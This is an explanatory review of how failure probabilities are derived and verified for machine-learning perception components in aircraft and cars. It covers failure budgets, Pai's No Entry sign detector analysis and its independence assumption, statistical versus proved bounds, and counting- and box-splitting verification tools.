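# Quantitative verification and generated test data for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

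## Learned components, safety targets and kinds of guarantee

Quantitative verification of a machine-learning component means establishing how likely the component is to do the wrong thing. It is part of the engineering of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, whose failure can injure or kill people. Engineers in these industries have used numerical failure targets for decades, but in aviation they apply the targets to hardware and assure software by other means. Neither approach works well for components that learn their behaviour from data. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to calculate or estimate a failure probability for these components, and the resulting figures differ a good deal in what they mean.

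### A detector that triggers the brakes

In a car with automatic emergency braking, software crops and rescales the camera's images, and a neural network marks the regions that contain pedestrians. Further software checks whether the marks persist over several images, and if they do, a controller applies the brakes. The developers collected images in which people had drawn boxes round the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusted the network's numerical weights until its output matched the boxes closely enough, so no programmer had to write a rule for recognising a pedestrian. The network, together with the processing before and after it, is a learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) draws the same boundary for an aircraft system that warns a taxiing crew of No Entry signs, because the safety assessment treats the whole package as one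 entity.

Developers also state the conditions in which the system should work, called its operational design domain, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Staying inside this domain is also a safety requirement, and meeting it can depend on the same fallible technology. For example, a system that uses a camera and a neural network to check for fog will sometimes make mistakes.

Engineers verify ordinary software against a written specification, which they use to review the code and derive tests. No such specification exists for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values in a way that covers a child half hidden by a parked van, a person in a wheelchair and someone carrying a mattress. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty for a car in an image. It concludes that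 the data serve as the specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly, meaning that for an input between two training examples, its output should lie between the correct outputs for those examples.

Reviewing the network itself does not help much either, because its logic consists of a very large number of weights rather than lines that a reviewer could read and approve. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page for developers, allows evidence from static analysis of the model and from testing on data kept apart from the training data, but notes that models without explainable logic are hard to analyse. The National Academies go further, holding that formal proof does not scale to large networks, so verification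 has to rely on testing.

Learned components will still make errors because training data have gaps, human annotators misplace bounding boxes, and learning methods accept mistakes on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones. Some networks also rely on the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs used the snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that system designers have to plan for this.

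### Severity, failure budgets and assurance levels

In the conventional approach to safety, engineers list the ways a function can fail, rate each failure by the severity of its effects, and set a maximum probability for it, which is lower for more severe effects. In aviation these limits are numerical, and those for large aircraft appear in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

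| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour, as an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
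| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour corresponds to one expected event in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure comes from fairly rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s during work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents as about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

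The FAA does not treat a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and the calculation is given little weight if experience indicates that the event can happen. Applicants do not have to run a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions.

Engineers use a fault tree to divide the allowed probability among the parts of the system. The tree is a diagram of the combinations of part failures that produce the condition. Each function or component's share is its failure budget, which aviation calls a quantitative safety objective. The scheme suits hardware because valves and relays wear out and break at rates manufacturers can measure.

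Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code that are present from the first day, not because it wears out. In *System Design and Analysis* (1988), since superseded by the 2024 circular, the FAA explained that it left software out of probability calculations because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing. Regulators instead assess how the software was developed. They assign each piece of software an assurance level, and the more severe the effects of its failure, the more rigour its developers must show. The guidance that the FAA recognises for airborne software consists of objectives, activities to meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that the developers have met them, and it does not produce a failure probability.

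A learned component does not fit this division of labour. Rigorous development finds and corrects mistakes, but a detector may miss one pedestrian in a thousand even if nobody made a mistake in developing it. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a failure budget for such components, and points out that current aviation guidance does not explain how to turn the budget into a requirement on the model.

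### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

A trained network that no longer learns in use is deterministic. It always produces the same output for the same image, so if it misclassifies an image once, it will do so every time. Such a failure is more like a software error than hardware wear, and seems at first to leave no room for chance.

The randomness lies in the inputs that the network meets. Pai defines the failure probability of a model *f* as

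$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where 1_f(x) equals 1 if the output for input *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr_X(x) is the probability that *x* turns up. The sum adds the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model errs. It equals the share of wrong outputs in an endless sequence of inputs drawn from that distribution.

A network's failure probability depends on its operational profile, the distribution of situations it meets in use, so a figure quoted without the profile has no definite meaning. Suppose that a network misses 0.1% of the pedestrians who appear in daylight and 5% of those who appear at night. If 2% of encounters happen at night, the overall miss probability is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.002. If the same car is used where 10% of encounters happen at night, the probability rises to about 0.006, although the network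 has not changed.

Pai's formula does not require *f* to be learned and would apply equally well to an ordinary program with errors. Recommended practice for fault trees admits only hardware failures as basic events, but Pai also includes the detector's insufficient performance. This is defensible because, as the National Academies explain, residual errors are normal in learned perception, not an oversight to correct before release. It does assume that the input distribution stays stable over the period to which the budget applies, since changes in traffic or weather change the failure probability.

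### The safety case

Budgets, assurance levels and test results come together in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The definition is close to the wording of a standard that *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) quotes. The parts are claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. For the braking system, with an invented target, a very short one might run:

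- **Claim:** within its operational design domain, the car fails to brake for at most one pedestrian in 10,000.
- **Argument:** braking fails only if the detector, the controller or the brakes fail; their failure budgets add up to less than the target, and each part meets its requirements.
- **Evidence:** the fault tree, the detector's test results, reliability data for the brakes, and the records of the software process.

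A real safety case breaks each of these lines into many sub-claims. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, asks developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning in this way. For a learned object-recognition sensor, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues from two directions. How the developers built the sensor gives some initial belief that it performs well, and real and simulated trials then confirm or revise that belief. The templates mark combining the two as technically challenging.

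### Yes-or-no and quantitative verification

The evidence for the detector can take several forms. Much of the early work on proving properties of neural networks tested whether any input in a given region violates the property. Meel (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, contrasts this with counting how many inputs satisfy the property. Quantitative verification does this counting, which establishes how probable a violation is and not only whether one can occur.

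When a component is checked against a safety target, a proof that no violation exists settles the matter for the input region it covers. But finding a violation tells the engineer very little, because almost any realistic detector errs on some input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) notes that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold.

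The two approaches can also rank networks differently. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) compares two classifiers, here called A and B, on disturbed versions of one image. The smallest disturbance that fools A is larger than the smallest one that fools B, so a yes-or-no check at a small radius favours A. Over a wider radius, most disturbed images fool A, while B still classifies most of them correctly. A is the safer choice against an attacker who looks for the weakest spot, and Baluta and colleagues concede that the smallest disturbance may be all that matters for such an opponent. B will fail less often when disturbances arise by chance, as with sensor noise, and a failure budget concerns this kind of failure.

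*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) gives a formal definition that combines the two. A network satisfies the property (I, O, p) if at least a proportion *p* of the volume of the input region I leads to outputs in the set O. When *p* = 1, this is essentially the yes-or-no property. Volume gives every input the same weight, so this proportion does not give the probability of failure on the road. Calculating that probability requires weighting the inputs by how often they occur, as Pai's sum does.

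### Sound bounds, statistical guarantees and degrees of belief

"The failure probability is below one in a thousand" can be a theorem, a test result or an opinion disciplined by data.

A sound bound is a limit proved mathematically for a given network and input distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, obtain one by dividing the input space into boxes. A verification tool proves that every input in some boxes gives a safe output, and that every input in others gives an unsafe one. The assumed distribution, a Gaussian, gives the probability of each box. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.990 and the unsafe ones 0.004, the probability of a safe output must lie between 0.990 and 0.996. The gap of 0.006 is the probability of the undecided boxes. The bound may not hold for a real vehicle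 if the verification tool has a fault, or if the network or input distribution in use differs from the one in the proof.

A statistical guarantee comes from testing. Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs independently from the operational profile and the component fails on none. If its failure probability were 0.001 or more, it would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.0497. The testers can therefore report with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. This confidence level is frequentist, meaning that the procedure gives a wrong limit at most 5% of the time over many uses, not that this particular component has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

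PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, gives guarantees of this type. It decides whether a property such as misclassification holds for at most a chosen fraction of inputs, and its answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a small margin around that fraction. The tester sets δ and the margin, and smaller values require more samples. Baluta and colleagues call the procedure "sound", which readers could take to mean that it gives a proved bound. A proved bound has no error probability δ.

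A statistical guarantee can be false because the sample was unlucky or because its members were not drawn independently from the conditions of use. Independence is easy to violate. As Pai notes, successive images from a moving vehicle's camera are correlated, so 3,000 frames from one drive are far from equivalent to 3,000 independent tests.

A Bayesian degree of belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability. The analyst starts with a prior, which expresses what seems plausible before the tests, and updates it with the results. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *k* failures in *n* independent trials, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1 and mean (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 3,000 trials without failure,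 the mean is about 0.00033, and the analyst believes with 95% probability that the failure probability is below 0.001.

That limit agrees with the frequentist one to three significant figures, which may be why people confuse them. But the Bayesian 95% does refer to this component, and the limit depends on the prior. An analyst whose prior knowledge was equivalent to 10,000 failure-free trials would put the 95% limit near 0.00023 after the same tests. A degree of belief is misleading if the prior is poorly justified or if the model used to update it does not match how failures occur. For example, a constant failure rate fits badly when failures cluster in fog. *CUBICS* (2026) cites Bayesian assessments of perception systems that let the rate vary with environmental conditions.

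The appropriate reading of a probability depends partly on how rare the event is. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the frequentist reading is preferable when the event is likely enough to occur in repeated trials, because it gives an objective estimate. It is unusable for highly severe failure conditions, where safety engineers instead compute the probability from assumptions about how component failures propagate. The Bayesian reading can apply a failure rate from a well-known context to a new one, but it introduces a subjective element.

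Degrees of belief also apply to the claims in a safety case. An assessor may be 90% sure that a car's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, where the 90% is the assessor's confidence in the claim about the car. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts the view of the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that confidence in a top-level claim is a degree of belief, most naturally expressed as a probability. Calculating that probability from the many sub-claims of a real case is harder. *Safe AI* (2022) lists several proposed methods, including Bayesian belief networks and the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, but cautions that they can produce implausible results.

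## From a system's failure budget to a requirement on the model

A fault tree can give a learned component a failure budget, but developers cannot train a network against it directly. The budget limits failures of the whole component per flight or per hour, whereas developers measure a detector's performance image by image. Pai works out the conversion between these measures for the system that warns a taxiing crew of No Entry signs.

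In this aircraft emergency braking system, a forward-facing camera films the taxiway and a neural network looks for a No Entry sign in each image. Post-processing software then decides from a run of images whether a sign is there. If so, a controller alerts the cockpit. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out and treats the system as an aid to the pilots, who are still expected to see the sign and slow down.

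### The component's share of the budget

Because the pilots are the main protection, a malfunction of the alert counts as a minor failure condition, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The example and its budgets come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai keeps the budgets but corrects the fault tree by classifying a missing alert as a malfunction rather than a loss of the alerting function, since the network can fail to detect a sign while all the equipment is working.

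The malfunction can start in the flight warning system, the braking controller or the learned component, whose errors the tree counts alongside hardware failures. The learned component is allowed to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because the assessment assumes an average of two signs per four-hour flight, it halves this probability to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states the result per taxi operation, but it is easiest to read as the probability of missing a given sign, which is 1 in 5,000.

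The design has a single channel, so the whole function fails if any element fails. Pai considers the budget conservative because a redundant design would allow each element to fail more often.

### From missed signs to missed images

The post-processing looks at twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore overlooks the sign when the network misses it in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If *p* is the same for all twelve images and the misses are independent, the number of misses *M* has a binomial distribution, and the probability of overlooking the sign is

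$$\Pr(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

For *p* = 0.1 the sum is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of twelve, and each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124.

Pai turns these two values into requirements. The network must miss the sign in at most 10% of test images, and its true miss probability over the inputs it will receive in use must be at most 12.4%. The difference allows for sampling error in the test.

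A network that fails on one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a component that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. The result depends heavily on how many detections the post-processing requires, as applying the same formula to neighbouring thresholds shows.

| Detections needed out of twelve | Probability of overlooking a sign if *p* = 0.1 | Highest *p* that meets the budget |
|---|---|---|
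| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.172 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 |

Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with limited justification, though they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Under the binomial formula, their values give 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget for one sign. This is also the allocation per flight before it was halved, so the two analyses may use different budgets as well as different distributions.

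### How many test images the requirement needs

A measured miss rate of 10% does not prove that the true rate is below 12.4%. To decide how many test images are enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. To keep the probability of an error larger than ε below δ, the number of samples η must satisfy

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^{2}} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

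Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 10⁻³. With these values, the test requires 26,393 independent images drawn from a representative distribution. If a network misses the sign in 10% of them, the testers can conclude that its true miss probability is at most 0.112, using a procedure whose probability of error is at most one in a thousand.

The inequality holds for any distribution of bounded values, so it is conservative for hits and misses. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, which would need only about 6,800 images for the same ε and δ. With either method, the number of images grows with the inverse square of the tolerance ε, so halving ε quadruples the test set.

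However large the sample, it supports a claim about missed images. The step from there to missed signs still rests on the binomial formula.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is hard to believe given the figures in the example. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs three seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or roughly 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. The images therefore show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. The network is deterministic and processes each image without using earlier ones, so if low sun washes out the sign in the first image, the network will probably miss it in the others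 too.

In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. The component then overlooks a sign with probability 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. The probability would be even higher, about 0.17, if misses always came in groups of exactly seven and still averaged 10%.

In a milder and more realistic case, glare affects one approach in a hundred and makes the network miss the sign in 90% of the images, while on all other approaches it misses the sign in just over 9%. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the per-image requirement. But it overlooks the sign on almost every approach with glare, or about 1% of all approaches, which is 50 times the budget. Whether this component is safe enough depends on how often glare occurs, and the average miss rate contains almost no information about that.

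The formula also makes very strict budgets look easy to meet. If the budget were a thousand times smaller (2 × 10⁻⁷), the permitted miss probability per image would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.044. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from multiplying probabilities as if the images were independent.

Dependence between samples also reduces what a test set can show. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition, such as clear weather, also held in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as an independent sample, 168 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. When they counted each continuous recording as one sample, only 5 were,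 all at a lenient limit of 10% included for exploration. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recorded scenes, and some of those scenes share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

Counted this way, Pai's 26,393 independent images would have to come from 26,393 separate approaches to a sign. Counting overlooked signs directly would require about 34,500 approaches without a failure for 99.9% confidence that the budget is met, so testing single images saves less effort than it first appears to.

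### Specifying a requirement and verifying it

Pai concedes that the independence condition is not met, but replies that the binomial model only defines the requirements. Verification has to use realistic, correlated data and check the component against every requirement, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. He adds that the requirements meet the budget by construction, and that they represent a tolerable worst case because random failure lies between perfect detection and consistent failure.

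The distinction between specifying and verifying is sound. Engineers often set a design target with a simplified model, and this is harmless if the later test does not rely on the same simplification. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ does not depend on any assumption about single images, so a component shown to meet it on representative approaches has met its budget, regardless of how its misses cluster.

But the reply also reduces the derived miss rate of 10% per image to a target for developers, and the evidence for safety has to come from tests on whole approaches. A test team that checked only the rate per image would accept the network with the glare problem. "By construction" is true only within the binomial model. The worst-case argument fails even if its premise is accepted, because if consistent failure is worse than random failure, requirements derived from random failure do not cover it.

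One of Pai's requirements does concern sequences. It sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for the twelve images, the mean plus one standard deviation, which allows two misses. Even if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, about one sequence in nine would have more than two. The ratio therefore cannot be a limit on every sequence, and Pai does not state how often a sequence may exceed it.

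A more promising remedy is to set a separate requirement for each condition. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) proposes that hazard analysis should produce limits on perception uncertainty for different driving situations, but it gives no numbers. In the glare example, a limit of 12.4% for approaches with glare would expose the problem. The binomial formula would also be easier to defend within a single condition, because the shared cause of the misses would no longer vary between approaches. Developers would still have to know which conditions matter and collect data from enough approaches in each.

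The question matters in practice because parts of Pai's work have informed the joint committees of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE that are drafting guidance for machine learning in aviation.

### False alarms

Pai analyses only situations in which a No Entry sign is present, and assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for one. However, the 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the fault tree covers both missing a real sign and confirming one that does not exist, so the analysis allots the whole budget to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic, and plans to extend the model to false detections.

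This omission affects the choice of threshold, because requiring five detections out of twelve instead of six reduces missed signs but increases false confirmations. If the network also reported a non-existent sign in 10% of images, independently for each image, a threshold of six would produce a false confirmation in about 0.05% of twelve-image sequences, and a threshold of five in about 0.4%. Aircraft also spend much of their taxiing time with no such sign in view, which gives false alarms more opportunities to occur.

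Patel and Jung had the opposite problem. Their limit applied to wrong detections, so the detector could meet it by discarding low-confidence detections. In the frame-by-frame analysis, thresholds that still met the 1% limit after conditions changed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. They conclude that a safety argument also needs a target for missed objects.

### A comparable derivation for motorway driving

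Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, base their target on the accident rate of human drivers instead of a table of severities. They take the human rate of severe accidents as one in 10⁵ hours and want an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better, which means at least 10⁶ hours between collisions. This is one of several proposals. Another, cited in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), limits safety-critical failures to about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

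In the model by Oboril and colleagues, a collision requires both a perception error and a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{1}\, p_{1} + \lambda_{2}\, p_{2}$$

Here λ is the collision rate, λ₁ is the rate of errors that exaggerate the danger, such as a phantom obstacle, and λ₂ is the rate of errors that understate it, such as a missed car. Each *p* is the probability of being in a situation where that type of error causes a collision. In an analysis of recorded traffic on German motorways, the rate of perception errors had to be below 10⁻⁵ per hour to reach 10⁶ hours between collisions. By the formula, about one error in ten would then occur in a situation where it causes a collision.

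Pai gives every missed image the same weight, but Oboril and colleagues count an error only if it changes what the car decides to do, for example when the car measures a safe distance to the vehicle ahead but the real distance is too short. They neglect false alarms in their motorway example because, at 130 km/h, a phantom obstacle that makes the car brake hard for a full second causes a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

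Pai assumes that images are independent of each other, and Oboril and colleagues assume that the perception error is independent of the traffic situation. The second assumption can fail too, for example when a lorry has overturned across a lane. The lorry is dangerous and also looks unlike most lorries in the training data. The motorway model can use separate rates for different road types and speed ranges, which captures some of the dependence between error and situation but would not capture it in this case.

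Another difficulty is that the probabilities of dangerous situations come from human driving, and an automated car that keeps longer gaps will meet these situations at a different rate. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes a similar objection to an example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a driving function performs inadequately without any fault. The example derives a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour from an accepted rate of harm, using factors that depend on the system and need their own validation.

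Some developers also rely on independence between sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes to reach 10⁷ hours between sensing failures with a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem that each achieve only 10⁴ hours. If each fails in a given hour with probability *q* = 10⁻⁴ and the failures have correlation ρ, both fail in the same hour with probability *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). This is 10⁻⁸ without correlation, which meets the target of 10⁻⁷, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the same correlation measure to examine how much test data redundant networks need.

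*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines patterns of errors over a whole driving scenario, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames, instead of treating single-frame errors as the hazard. It identifies which patterns would cause a crash in that scenario, limits how often each may occur under different perception conditions, and then derives limits for individual frames. For the No Entry sign, the corresponding pattern would be seven or more misses in twelve images, with separate limits for glare, rain and darkness.

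## Calculating a network's failure probability by analysis

For some networks, engineers can calculate the failure probability from the weights instead of estimating it from tests. They need the network *f*, a probability distribution for its input *X*, and a set *U* of outputs that count as unsafe. The calculation gives two numbers, ℓ and *u*, such that

$$\ell \le \Pr(f(X) \in U) \le u$$

The network meets the failure budget for that input distribution if *u* is below the budget, and does not meet it if ℓ is above the budget. If the budget lies between the two bounds, the analyst has to narrow the gap to get an answer. Both bounds are sound, so an unlucky sample cannot make them wrong. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which rises steeply with the number of inputs.

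### A worked example with one neuron

The following network has two inputs and one neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The function max(0, *z*), known as ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit square and outputs above 0.5 are unsafe. The output exceeds 0.5 only where *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5. This region is a triangle in one corner of the square with two sides of length 0.5, so the failure probability is its area, 0.125.

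Nobody can read off the unsafe region of a network with hundreds of neurons in this way, so verification tools approximate. A common technique, linear relaxation, encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. Here *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and on this interval the ReLU is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2 and never below the line *z*. Therefore

$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 \;\le\; f(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}$$

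The upper line exceeds 0.5 where *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1, which is half the square. The lower line exceeds 0.5 only on the triangle. The failure probability therefore lies between 0.125 and 0.5. The lower bound is exact, but we can't tell this from the calculation. The constant zero is also a valid lower line and would have given a lower bound of 0.

The analyst can narrow the gap by splitting the problem according to the sign of *z*. Where *z* is negative, the output is 0, which is never unsafe. Where *z* is zero or positive, the output equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 and no relaxation is needed, so the unsafe part has a probability of exactly 0.125. The total over both cases is 0.125, so one split closes the gap.

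The analyst can also split the unit square of inputs into four smaller squares. The output cannot exceed 0.5 in three of them, so only the top right square is undecided and the bounds are 0 and 0.25. Cutting that square into four produces one safe square, one unsafe square (apart from a corner point of probability zero) and two undecided ones, and the bounds become 0.0625 and 0.1875. Each further round halves the gap between the bounds but doubles the number of undecided squares, because the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1.5 still passes through some of them. After nine rounds the gap is just below 0.001 and 256 squares are still undecided.

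The number of undecided boxes grows faster when the network has more inputs. With five inputs, the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions is a four-dimensional surface, so halving the sides of the boxes multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 16.

The failure probability also depends on the input distribution. If both inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, *z* is never negative, so the analysis is exact without any splitting. The unsafe triangle fills half of this smaller square, so the failure probability is 0.5, four times as high as before.

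### Why exact answers are expensive

The example needed one split because it had one neuron. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, although many cannot occur. Better software will probably not remove this difficulty entirely, because computer scientists believe this class of problems has no fast general solution.

The class is called #P (pronounced "sharp P") and consists of problems of counting solutions, where each proposed solution is easy to check. A standard example is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Meel and colleagues prove that counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard even for very simple networks. Their proof converts any logical formula into a network and a property, so that the number of inputs with the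 property equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast, exact method of counting inputs for networks would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly.

The proof also shows that no fast randomised method can estimate the count to within a chosen factor on every network, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different are equal. If the count is zero, an estimate within any factor of it must also be zero, so such a method could tell whether a formula has a solution, which is already a hard problem.

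This result is consistent with random testing, which estimates a probability to within a chosen margin rather than a chosen factor. A margin of 0.01 is useful when the failure probability is 0.1 but not when it is 10⁻⁶. The theorem therefore matters most for the rare failures that strict failure budgets concern.

Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that #P-hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. In one of their experiments, on four inputs from US census data, the running time hardly changed as they enlarged the network from 10 neurons to 10,000. They caution that the larger networks were no better at the task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries, but the experiment still suggests that the number of neurons is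 a poor predictor of how difficult verification is.

### Counting violations in a binarized network

NPAQ, a tool that Meel and colleagues presented in 2019, was an early attempt to count with a guarantee. It handles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values. These networks need little memory, so developers use them on small devices. They also translate naturally into logic, which NPAQ exploits in three steps.

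1. **Turn each neuron into a rule.** In an example by Meel and colleagues, the weights, bias and normalisation of a neuron with three inputs reduce to "output 1 if at least two of the inputs are 1".
2. **Turn the rules into a logical formula.** This step introduces auxiliary variables. Common translations guarantee only that the new formula has a solution if the old one does, and they can change the number of solutions. NPAQ uses a translation that preserves the count over the original variables.
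3. **Count approximately.** A random hash function divides the solutions into small buckets of roughly equal size. A solver lists the solutions in one bucket, and the tool scales the number up to all buckets.

The analyst chooses ε and δ, and the result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. This is not a sound bound, because the tool can be wrong with probability up to δ. But the randomness comes from the hash function, not from the choice of test inputs, so rare violations are no harder to count than common ones. Meel and colleagues report that the running time does not depend on the count.

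The team applied NPAQ to 84 networks trained on handwritten digits or census records. The networks had one to three internal layers of 50 to 200 neurons, and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems, each within 24 hours.

These networks are larger than most others in this section, but few safety-critical components use binarized networks. NPAQ also gives every input the same weight, whatever the operational profile. To fix this, Meel and colleagues suggest weighted counting, which they leave to future work.

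### Dividing the input space into boxes

Boetius and colleagues work with ordinary networks and with distributions that are not uniform. Their method is a form of branch and bound, a general technique that repeatedly splits a problem and discards the parts it has settled:

1. Start with one box that contains all possible inputs, and with the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, and use linear relaxation to bound the network's output over each.
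3. If a box cannot produce an unsafe output, subtract its probability from the upper bound. If it can produce only unsafe outputs, add its probability to the lower bound.
4. Cut every box that is still undecided in two, and return to step 2.

The bounds are valid at every stage, so the analyst can stop whenever they are tight enough.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to uncrewed aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The table shows how often three of the networks violate a standard safety property when the inputs are uniformly distributed over the region where the property applies. The last two columns give results from tools by Marzari and colleagues.

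| Network | Proved bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate (time taken) | Upper limit with 99.9% confidence (time taken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

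Marzari and colleagues' tool ProVe_SLR also splits the input space, but continues until it has computed the exact rate. Their other tool, ε-ProVe, enumerates regions it classifies as safe and treats the rest as potentially unsafe. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so its upper limit on the rate comes with a confidence level.

Giving up certainty did not always save time. For networks 4-3 and 5-8, the proved upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the limit that ε-ProVe took about a minute to compute. In a wider comparison, Boetius and colleagues obtained a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases. They used a desktop without a graphics processor, whereas Marzari and colleagues measured the exact tool's times on more powerful hardware.

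The bounds tighten slowly, for the reason shown in the one-neuron example. Between one minute and one hour of computing, the gap for networks 4-3 and 5-8 shrank by a factor of about 2.6. With five inputs, each halving of the gap requires about 16 times as many boxes, so 60 times as much computing should narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.8.

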